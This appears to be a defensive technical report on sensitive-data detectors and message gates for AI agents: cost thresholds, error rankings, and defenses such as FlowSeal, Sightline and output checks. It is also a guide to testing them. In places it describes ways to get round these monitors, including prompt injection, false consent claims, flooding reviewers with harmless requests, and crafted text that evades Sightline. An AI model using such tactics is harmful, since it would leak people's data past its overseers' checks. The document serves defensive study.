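Let p be the probability that a result contains sensitive data, given what the detector found. Let M be the cost of leaving a sensitive result unlabeled, and F the cost of labeling a harmless one. Setting the label has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and leaving it off has an expected cost of pM. Setting it is therefore cheaper when

p > F / (F + M).

If a leak is 50 times as harmful as a wrongly blocked email, and each missed detection causes one leak while each false alarm blocks one email, then blocking is the better choice when the chance that an email contains sensitive data is above 1/51, or about 2%. If a leak is ten times as harmful, the threshold is about 9%. A detector whose labels are right only 49% of the time is well above both thresholds, so by this standard its labels are worth obeying.

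The rule also applies to results in which the detector found nothing. With 90% recall, 0.55% of those are sensitive, so the company can leave them unlabeled. With 60% recall and the same false-positive rate, 2.2% are sensitive, which is above the threshold. The company should then treat every result as sensitive, so it gains nothing from running the detector. If a scan never ran, p is the base rate of 5%, so the company should label that result too.

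But most misses don't lead to a leak, and even a correct label blocks some legitimate emails. Let q be the probability that an outside email written after a sensitive read would disclose the data improperly, and let a leak cost L times as much as a blocked legitimate email. Blocking an email is worthwhile when pqL > 1 − pq, or

p > 1 / (q(L + 1)).

With L = 50, the threshold depends heavily on q:

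| Share of emails after a sensitive read that would leak (q) | Threshold for p |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2% |
| 62% | 3% |
| 10% | 20% |
| 2% | 98% |
| 1% | Blocking is never worthwhile |

The last row means that if only one email in 100 would leak, a ban does more harm than good even when the label is certainly correct.

*AgentLeak* gives some idea of how high q can be. Agents built on five models sent sensitive data to outside tools in 62% to 86% of scenarios, depending on the model, in a sample of 100 scenarios per model. At those rates, the threshold would be 2% to 3%. But the benchmark typically gives agents 29 private fields when the task needs only three, so leaks are probably less common in ordinary support work. Attacks also raise q. In the benchmark's adversarial tests, 80% of attacks extracted at least one sensitive field.

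The company can also choose a detector's score threshold by weighing the harm from each type of error. *AgentLeak* reports error rates for its language-model judge at several thresholds. The table applies these rates to 1,000 results, 50 of which are sensitive, and gives the total harm as an equivalent number of false labels.

| Judge's threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Misses | False labels | Total cost if a miss costs 50 | Total cost if a miss costs 5 |
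|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 97.2% | 12.4% | 1.4 | 118 | 188 | 125 |
| 0.65 | 96.0% | 8.9% | 2.0 | 85 | 185 | 95 |
| 0.72 | 92.6% | 4.8% | 3.7 | 46 | 231 | 64 |
| 0.80 | 85.4% | 2.1% | 7.3 | 20 | 385 | 56 |
| 0.85 | 78.7% | 1.2% | 10.7 | 11 | 544 | 65 |

Of these settings, 0.65 does the least total harm if a miss is 50 times as harmful as a false label, and 0.80 does the least if a miss is five times as harmful. *AgentLeak* uses 0.72, which keeps false positives below 5% and F1 close to its maximum. That setting suits a company only if a miss is about ten times as harmful as a false label. The rates come from only 100 sensitive and 100 harmless pieces of text, so the differences between neighboring rows may not be reliable.

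### If the gate asks a person

When a gate asks for approval instead of blocking an email, a false label seems to do little harm, because it takes only a few seconds of someone's time. Under the formula, the company could then label results on very weak evidence, provided the person reads each request.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of these prompts probably concern safe commands, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. In a more direct test, described by the blog Hyrax, testers stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). Their rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier stopped 89%. Anthropic used such comparisons to justify replacing prompts with the classifier, and approving a command differs from approving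 an email. Still, if reviewers stop only one leak in seven, even correct labels will prevent few leaks.

False labels make this worse by using up reviewers' attention. If 49% of labels are correct and one in ten emails sent after a sensitive read is improper, only about 5% of approval requests would deserve a refusal. Axelsson expected a security officer in a similar position to learn to ignore all alarms, and mentioned old advice to defeat a building's alarm system in the daytime, when the guards are used to false alarms. An attacker could similarly have an agent make many harmless requests before the harmful one.

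Kolluri and colleagues propose measuring the burden on reviewers by counting the actions that break a rule, and so need approval, in the tasks that an agent completes successfully. On AgentDojo, basic label tracking reduced this count by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing task completion. However, the labels came with the benchmark setup, not from an error-prone detector. A company could do the count once with its own detector's labels and once with hand-checked labels. The difference would show how many approval requests the detector's errors cause.

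### If the system redacts or only logs

With redaction, every miss matters, not just the lone ones, but a false finding does less harm than a false label. Redaction also appears to reduce task success only modestly. *AgentLeak* tested a filter that masked private fields in messages between agents and in shared memory, unless the task required them. In 120 scenarios, leaks through these channels fell from 31.5% to 2.4%, and task success fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. This drop of 4.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 8.2) occurred mostly in scenarios where agents needed to share data. The filter used the benchmark's own list of private and permitted fields, so the drop includes little or none of the harm that a detector's false alarms would add. In separate experiments, *Facts Without Rules* (2026) found that redaction left task success essentially unchanged.

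Ogundoyin and Ikram cite the drop in task success in *AgentLeak* as 4.7 points in one place and as 30 to 65 points in another. The larger figure doesn't match the redaction test. It may come from a separate test of 50 scenarios, but the 35% to 65% reported there is the task success rate of agents that shared no data, not a reduction.

If the system only logs findings, the detector can't prevent a leak. The company can still use a correct label afterwards to identify which key to replace or which customer to inform. A false label wastes a few minutes of an investigator's time. This case most resembles intrusion detection, because the log is useful only as long as someone reads it.

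### If the rule imposes a duty

Some rules require an action instead of forbidding one. For example, an agent that opens a file containing personal data might have to record its reason before the task ends. A false label then leads to one unnecessary entry, no matter how early it appears or how many emails follow. If the detector misses the data, the agent skips the entry, and nobody is likely to notice because no action is blocked.

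A company should also require stronger evidence for a duty that is hard to undo than for a request to record a reason. Suppose the agent must revoke any working key it finds in a ticket. If the scanner reports a key that the company's website depends on, and someone had deliberately put it in the ticket as part of a secure handover, the agent could take the website offline. The scanner would have correctly identified the key, but revoking it could do more harm than leaving it alone.

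### A ranking for persistent bans

For a gate that blocks outside messages for the rest of the session, the error types rank roughly as follows, by the harm that a single error can do:

| Error | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Missed lone credential | A log with one unrecognized key | No other finding sets the label, and a leak gives an outsider access |
| Missed contextual fact | "Out Tuesdays for chemo" | A leak is permanent, but a name nearby often sets the label |
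| Unscanned result | A scan that timed out | Anything could be in it, but the system can record that the scan failed |
| Harmless identifier flagged | A ticket number in the format of a Social Security number | The gate blocks all later outside messages |
| Correct but irrelevant finding | A sender's address in an inbox | The block is the same, though the finding is accurate |
| Wrong type | A card number reported as a Social Security number | None, if one label covers both types |
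| Wrong boundary | Only half of a password marked | None, because any overlap sets the label |

The order of the top two is debatable. A company can revoke a leaked key once it learns of the leak, but it can't take back a diagnosis that a contractor has read. *AgentLeak* gives diagnoses the maximum severity of 1.0, the same as Social Security numbers, and gives email addresses and phone numbers 0.5. Contextual facts rank second here only because they usually appear with other personal data. If the manager's message about buying a competitor contains no name or number, missing it ranks first, alongside missing the lone key.

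Ranking errors by their total effect would also change the order, because irrelevant findings are so common. Nearly every message in an inbox contains an email address. If the rule counts any address as personal data, even a perfect recognizer labels the inbox on the first read, and the gate then works like Schneider's rule against sending anything after reading a file. Improving the detector can't help, because the problem is which types of data the rule covers.

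A wrong type matters more if each type has its own label, and a wrong boundary matters more if the system redacts the detected text.

### High recall, or a gate that stays on

There is a good argument for prioritizing recall, because a leaked customer list can't be retrieved, while a wrongly blocked email can still be sent the next morning. In Ogundoyin and Ikram's tests, missed values caused nearly all of the remaining disclosures. If leaks are harmful and fairly likely, comparing the harm from each kind of error favors a high-recall detector even when half its labels are wrong.

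That argument assumes the gate stays on. Basak and colleagues cite a warning by Chess and McGraw that a high share of false positives can lead to 100% false negatives, because people stop using the tool. They call this alert fatigue. Similarly, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an option in its coding agent that turns off all permission prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that some developers use it.

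False alarms are only part of the reason people override a check. *Why secret detection tools are not enough* (Rahman, Imtiaz and colleagues, 2022) studied a software company whose scanner blocked uploads containing possible secrets. Developers could remove the secret, abandon the upload, or bypass the warning once or permanently. Developers classified 50% of the warnings as false positives, but they also bypassed warnings because they were short of time, found it hard to remove a secret from old versions of the code, or thought the risk was low. Even a scanner with no false positives would therefore not have ended the bypassing. The company could tolerate bypasses because later scans searched for the secrets that developers had let through, but an email sent to an outsider gets no such second check.

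The settings in *AgentLeak* show how users turning off the gate could cancel out the benefit of higher recall. At a threshold of 0.60, the judge has 97% recall but would falsely label 93% of sessions with 20 harmless results. At 0.85, it has 79% recall and would falsely label 21% of them. If everyone kept the gate on at 0.85, the 0.60 threshold would catch more leaks only if fewer than 19% of users turned the gate off. More than that would probably turn off a gate that blocks nearly every harmless session.

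High recall is most justified for credentials with distinctive formats, because a scanner can look for them without raising many false alarms. It is least justified for names and email addresses, which appear in most of what a support assistant reads and which the assistant often needs in order to contact people.

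## What reduces the costly errors?

Moving a detector's threshold only trades missed data for false labels, or the reverse. To reduce one error without adding as much of the other, a system needs more information. Live verification and fine-tuning improve the detector itself. A company can also use what it knows about data types, its tools and its own records, or check again when the agent tries to send something.

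### Thresholds and gates for each type of data

Hsu and Berlin set a separate threshold for each type. They chose the lowest one at which a detector wrongly reported that type in at most 0.1% of 100,000 real chatbot conversations. Because they scored whole conversations, this is close to the false-positive rate of a label. At these thresholds, recall on the AI4Privacy texts, under their own annotations, was:

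| Type | Hsu and Berlin's recognizer | NVIDIA's GLiNER model |
|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 99.9% | 98% |
| Credit card numbers | 98% | 69% |
| Social Security numbers | 92% | 49% |
| Phone numbers | 90% | 81% |
| Tax numbers | 85% | 64% |

The comparison favors their recognizer, which learned from annotations made in the same way. But it shows that a strict limit on false alarms causes almost no additional email addresses to be missed, while many more of some kinds of numbers are missed.

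The 0.1% limit applies to each type separately. A recognizer that looks for 12 types could wrongly flag up to 1.2% of harmless results, and 21% of sessions with 20 harmless results would then get a false label. If only four types could trigger the ban on outside messages, at most 8% of these sessions would be banned by mistake. A company could ban outside messages when the recognizer finds a password or card number, but only log findings of names and email addresses. This would also reduce the harm from correct but irrelevant findings.

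Mislabeling the type of data does more harm when each type has its own gate. In one of Hsu and Berlin's examples, a GLiNER model reports a German customer's card number as a phone number. If the gate for phone numbers only logs them, the card number can leave. Types that a detector often confuses should share a gate.

Thresholds chosen on chatbot conversations may not suit database rows and logs, so a company should set them using a large sample of its own harmless results. Even if a detector flags none of 3,000 harmless results, its false-positive rate could still be about 0.1%.

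### Labeling if either of two detectors fires

A second detector can catch what the first one misses, but it also adds false alarms. *The Text Beside the Image* (Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues, 2026) combined up to 15 detectors on medical reports, court judgments, news and email. On email, flagging everything that any of 13 detectors found caught 99.1% of the text that identified people, but also flagged 38% of the harmless text. Requiring two detectors to agree reduced the share of identifying text caught to 83.1%.

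Marking 38% of the harmless text is a bigger problem for labels than for redaction. The emails averaged about 260 tokens, so the 13 detectors together would label practically all of them as containing sensitive data. Smaller combinations also mark more harmless text as they find more identifying text. One fast detector found 69% of the identifying text in emails and marked 12% of the rest, while a combination of three fast detectors found 92% and marked 26% of the rest.

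The best way to judge a second detector is by the labels only it adds. Suppose 50 of 1,000 results are sensitive, and the first detector labels 40 of those and 19 harmless ones. The second adds 5 correct labels and 19 false ones. Overall precision falls from 68% to 54%, but only 21% of the added labels are correct. By the cost threshold, the second detector is clearly worth having if most emails sent after a sensitive read would leak sensitive data, and barely worth having if one in ten would.

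A company can also use each detector only for the types of data it finds well. For example, Gitleaks often missed database and server addresses in the 2023 comparison, so a company that runs it could add only TruffleHog's rules for those addresses and avoid the false alarms from TruffleHog's other rules.

Running one language model several times works somewhat like adding detectors. *An Agentic Workflow for Detecting Personally Identifiable Information in Crash Narratives* (2026) pools findings from several runs, which recovers data that a single run misses but adds false alarms, especially for strings of letters and digits. A second model then checks the context for evidence and rejects some of the false alarms. Such a verifier can improve precision, but it can't recover data that every run missed.

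### Labeling some sources by default

If a company knows that nearly every record in its personnel system is sensitive, it can label everything from that system as sensitive without running a detector. This removes all misses there, including those a detector could make on notes about illnesses, encoded values and scans that time out, but it also falsely labels every harmless result from that system.

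Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much of the source is sensitive. The table uses invented sources and a detector with 80% recall and a 4% false-positive rate:

| Source | Share of results that are sensitive | Sensitive among flagged results | Sensitive among unflagged results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personnel records | 90% | 99% | 65% |
| Customer database | 50% | 95% | 17% |
| Support tickets | 5% | 51% | 1% |
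| Public help pages | 0.1% | 2% | 0.02% |

If a leak is ten times as harmful as a wrongly blocked email, labeling data as sensitive reduces expected harm when the probability that it is sensitive is above about 9%. The company should then label everything from the first two sources, because data from them is too likely to be sensitive even when the detector finds nothing. It should still use the detector to decide which support tickets to label.

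The opposite default suits the help pages. They are already public, so sending their contents to a contractor reveals nothing new, and 98% of the detector's findings there would be wrong. If the scanner finds a working key on a public page, the company needs to replace the key but doesn't need to stop the agent's email.

Defaults can also apply to parts of a source. A query that returns only an order's status could go unlabeled, while one that returns the contact details or the notes column would get a label. The notes column needs a label because agents often write unnecessary private facts into such fields.

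### Matching against registered records

Detectors look for kinds of data. A company can instead register the particular records it wants to protect. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) built FlowSeal, which does this for a personal assistant with access to someone's private data.

Before the assistant starts work, a person or program registers each sensitive record with its text, category, owner and permitted recipients. When a tool returns a result, software outside the assistant's model searches the result for registered records and tracks what the assistant has read. If the assistant summarizes two records, the summary can go only to recipients permitted to receive both.

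The software also intercepts every attempt to send or share something. It lets messages to trusted recipients through and stops messages to blocked ones. For anyone else, a separate language model compares the outgoing text with the protected records that the recipient isn't cleared to see, and outputs only "safe" or "blocked". The model doesn't receive the conversation, so an outsider can't influence its output with a story about why the disclosure is appropriate.

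FlowSeal treats all registered records as already read when the session starts, so a registered phone number stays protected even if the search later fails to recognize it in a tool result. However, the checking model may have to compare each message with every registered record, which is easier for one person's diagnoses than for a database of 100,000 customers.

For Dana's ticket, this approach would avoid the false alarm about order number 4000002026110781, because it isn't a registered card number. It could also protect the chemotherapy appointments, which have no fixed format, if somebody had registered them.

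Shim and colleagues tested FlowSeal against outsiders who tried to extract private data through false claims of consent or requests that looked like ordinary shared work. With FlowSeal, 0% to 3.3% of the protected items leaked, depending on the set of attacks. The assistant completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% under the best of five other defenses, which leaked up to 55% of the items. The tests didn't include planted instructions that take over the agent, like those in the Supabase demonstration, so they don't show how well FlowSeal would stop such attacks.

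Shim and colleagues also replaced the checking model with a fixed answer, using one kind of attack to measure leaks:

| Answer about unknown recipients | Items leaked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| The model's comparison | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| Always "blocked" | 1.3% | 0% |
| Always "safe" | 24.9% | 79.4% |

The second row is in effect a permanent ban on writing to outsiders. The assistant completed no tasks because the test treated every recipient as unknown. (Such a ban should leak nothing, so the 1.3% may reflect mistakes by the language model that judged the leaks.) The comparison therefore makes the system usable, but is also the system's main weakness. Shim and colleagues prove that nothing from a protected record can reach an unauthorized recipient unless the checking model wrongly outputs "safe". In practice, the checking model sometimes misses rephrased details and sometimes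 blocks harmless messages that mention a record without revealing its content.

The proof also covers only registered records. In one failed test, FlowSeal released a health detail that nobody had registered. This is a serious limitation for support tickets, which bring in new data all day. Dana's phone number may already be in the customer database, but the password Bluebird7 first appears in the ticket.

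Registering each ticket in full as it arrives wouldn't solve the problem. The checking model must block anything derived from a protected record, so it should also block an email to the contractor about the export fault. Someone or something must first pick out the sensitive parts of the ticket, which is a detector's job. Matching can replace a detector for data the company already holds, but not for data customers have just written.

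The 72.4% figure covers only tasks that didn't require protected data. In another test, the assistant had a legitimate reason to share such data, and the owner would consent if asked. With FlowSeal, only 32.7% of the items reached the recipient, compared with 61% to 86% under the other defenses tested, partly because the assistant asked for consent less often. FlowSeal thus reduces leaks but also withholds more data that the assistant should share.

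### Removing labels from data that had no influence

Even a correct label does harm when it spreads to a message that the sensitive data never influenced. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tries to remove such labels by examining the language model's internal computation.

Most language models are transformers, in which attention weights determine how much each position in the text draws on earlier ones. Sightline runs the recorded input and output through the model once and measures how strongly the output attended to each input. Models also attend to text that they don't use, so a classifier trained on labeled examples predicts which inputs influenced the output. Sightline then uses further examples to set a threshold that misses at most a chosen share of the inputs that did influence the output.

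The paper tests Sightline on 120 steps by an agent under attack in AgentDojo. With the limit set at 5%, Sightline removed 50.0% of the label creep. It lost an average of 3.9% of the true flows per recorded session. A rule against acting on untrusted data still caught all 34 calls that carried out an attack.

The labels in this test marked data as untrusted, not as sensitive, so the results may not carry over. A sensitive ticket can matter even if it affects only one word of a long email. In a larger test on individual model calls from software projects, Sightline removed 44% to 66% of the unnecessary labels while losing about 1% of the true flows. That test covered ordinary program inputs, not sensitive data in particular.

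Halving label creep frees fewer than half of the wrongly blocked emails, because some emails carry labels from several irrelevant results. If an email carries labels from three, the gate lets it through only if Sightline removes all three. This happens one time in eight if the removals are independent. The risk of losing a label that should have stayed also grows with the number of emails. At a loss rate of 3.9%, the chance of at least one such loss is 18% over five emails from separate sessions.

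The limit on losses holds only on average, and only if new data resembles the examples used to set the threshold. An attacker can write text unlike those examples. The paper also proves that an input that receives almost no attention can still change the output. A company might therefore use Sightline to release emails when the detector finds an ordinary business address, but keep the full restriction when it finds a password.

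Sightline takes 0.12 to 0.20 seconds per call. It needs access to a model's internals. If the model is closed, an open model can process the same text instead, with nearly the same accuracy on average. Sightline can't help when a detector misses sensitive data, because there is no label to keep.

### A second check at the moment of sending

Arcjet's *Agent guards for Mastra* describes an agent that may read a client's bank details but not email them. When the agent calls the email tool, the software checks that the recipient is on an approved list and that the message contains no bank account or routing number. The agent can therefore send "Your report is ready" to an approved client even after reading the bank details. Checking each email this way reduces the harm from false and irrelevant labels, because the software doesn't have to block every message once the agent has read data labeled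 sensitive.

Scanning outgoing text can't simply replace scanning the tool result, because a pattern that finds an account number won't find a sentence that describes a client's debts. Detection may also be harder there, since Ogundoyin and Ikram measured much lower recall on tool arguments than on tool outputs. In Shim and colleagues' comparison, one defense that checks only outgoing text completed 25.1% of harmless tasks and still leaked 54% to 64% of the items under their three new kinds of attack. These results come from only one implementation.

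The two checks work better together if the second looks for the information the first found. *AgentPrivArena* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) uses one language-model step to list the private information in each batch of tool results, including whom it concerns and who should receive it. Before the agent sends anything, another step compares the message with this list and lets it through, makes details more general, or blocks it. Across five agents and 389 tasks, the share of tasks with a leak fell from 46.8% to 17.8%, while average helpfulness hardly changed (from 2.60 to 2.59 on a 0–3 scale).

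The leak rate also depended on the question given to the second step. When the question was whether a fact identified someone, 26.5% of tasks still leaked, compared with 17.8% when it was whether sharing the fact was appropriate for this recipient and purpose. The second step still depends on the first, because it judges each message against the list and may miss anything that isn't on it.

A company also has to decide when the second check runs. Suppose labeling catches 90% of sensitive results, the second check catches 90% of the leaks it examines, and their errors are independent. If the check runs only on emails from labeled sessions, the combination stops 81% of leaks, compared with 90% for a ban based on the label alone. But after 20 harmless results with a 5% false-positive rate, the ban has a 64% chance of blocking an email sent at the end of the session. Adding a second check that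 wrongly blocks 5% of harmless emails reduces this to about 3%.

Checking every outside email, whether or not the session is labeled, avoids the loss of recall but takes more computation. The label can then be used to set how strict each check is. An email from an unlabeled session might need only a pattern scan, while one sent after the agent has read a password might need comparison by a language model or approval from a person.

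### Trials in which the gate only logs

If a company first runs the gate in log-only mode, it can find many false alarms before they block anything. Merge's *AI guardrails* describes rules written in plain English, which a language model applies to tool requests, tool results or both. For credentials in tool results, Merge suggests logging for a week, reading what the rule caught, and only then switching to blocking. Arcjet's drafted rules also start in a mode that doesn't block, and a developer can't publish a live rule without at least one stored test.

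A trial doesn't correct errors by itself, and leaks can continue while it runs. If staff read only what the rule caught, they can find harmless tickets that it flagged but not passwords that it missed. For a persistent label, the log should also record every later message that the gate would have blocked, because one false finding in the morning might lead to 12 blocked emails by the evening.

A log with few or no alerts can be misleading for other reasons. If Merge's evaluating model is unavailable, the tool call continues, and the software records a failed evaluation instead of a pass. Arcjet warns that a mistyped input name can produce a rule that never applies, and that an agent may decide not to send anything. In a test, either can look like a working gate. Staff should therefore check for a recorded decision to block, not just that no email was sent.

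### A test on the company's own sessions

To measure misses, reviewers have to read results that the detector left unlabeled. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026) audits only what the detector reported. It checks a sample of 1,750 findings by hand and estimates that about 278,000 of the 1.28 million reported phone numbers are real. This measures the detector's precision on phone numbers, but not how many it missed.

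Suppose a company has recorded 20,000 tool results, of which its detector labeled 1,200. Reviewers read 300 labeled results and 300 unlabeled ones, without knowing which are which. They find sensitive data in 180 of the labeled results and 3 of the unlabeled ones. Scaling up each sample gives:

| | Labeled | Unlabeled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 720 | 188 | 908 |
| Harmless | 480 | 18,612 | 19,092 |
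| Total | 1,200 | 18,800 | 20,000 |

Estimated precision is 60%, the false-positive rate is 2.5%, and recall is 79%. The recall estimate is uncertain because it depends heavily on the only three misses reviewers found. The true number of misses could plausibly be from about 40 to 540, which puts recall between 57% and 95%. If reviewers read 3,000 unlabeled results and found 30 misses, the range would narrow to 73–85%. Reviewers should therefore spend most of their time on unlabeled results.

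Reviewers can find misses faster by reading more results from tools that often return sensitive data, or results in which a second detector found something. They still need to read a random sample of the rest, because otherwise the test has the same flaw as *SecretBench*, which leaves out secrets that neither of its two scanners found. The company also has to weight each group by its actual share of all results.

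The reviewers should score whole results, because those are what the gate acts on. For each result, they can record whether it contains sensitive data, which types, and whether the label is right. Scores for spans can mislead in either direction. In Maier and colleagues' test, the 13 detectors caught 99.1% of the text that identified people in emails, yet 5.9% of the messages still contained an identifier of some type. A company that redacts needs the second figure, but one that only labels needs to know how many sensitive messages had no findings, which neither figure shows.

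The next step is to replay recorded sessions through the gate. For each message to an outsider, reviewers decide whether the recipient should have received it, and the software determines whether the gate would have blocked it. This gives the number of leaks the gate would miss and the number of legitimate messages it would block. Repeating the replay with the reviewers' labels in place of the detector's separates the detector's errors from the rule's. If the gate still blocks most legitimate messages when every label is correct, the company needs to change the rule rather than improve the detector.

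Real leaks may be too rare to count, so some test sessions should contain invented secrets. If each secret includes a unique marker, a simple search can find exact copies without false alarms. But in *AgentLeak*, markers accounted for only 8% of the detected leaks, patterns for another 10%, and a language model for the remaining 82%, so a marker search alone would make almost any gate look safe. People should check a sample of the cases the model flagged as leaks and a sample of those it didn't.

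A replay also can't show how the agent would have reacted to a block. The agent might give up, ask the user, or reword the message and try again. With FlowSeal, blocked assistants often rewrote their messages and sent them again, and the average number of model calls per run rose from about 47 to 57. Part of the test should therefore run live in an isolated copy of the company's systems. Wang and Zhang did this with real email, chat and calendar software, filled with invented records and reset before each task. In such a test, the company can count completed tasks as well as leaks, so an agent that sends nothing doesn't get a perfect score.
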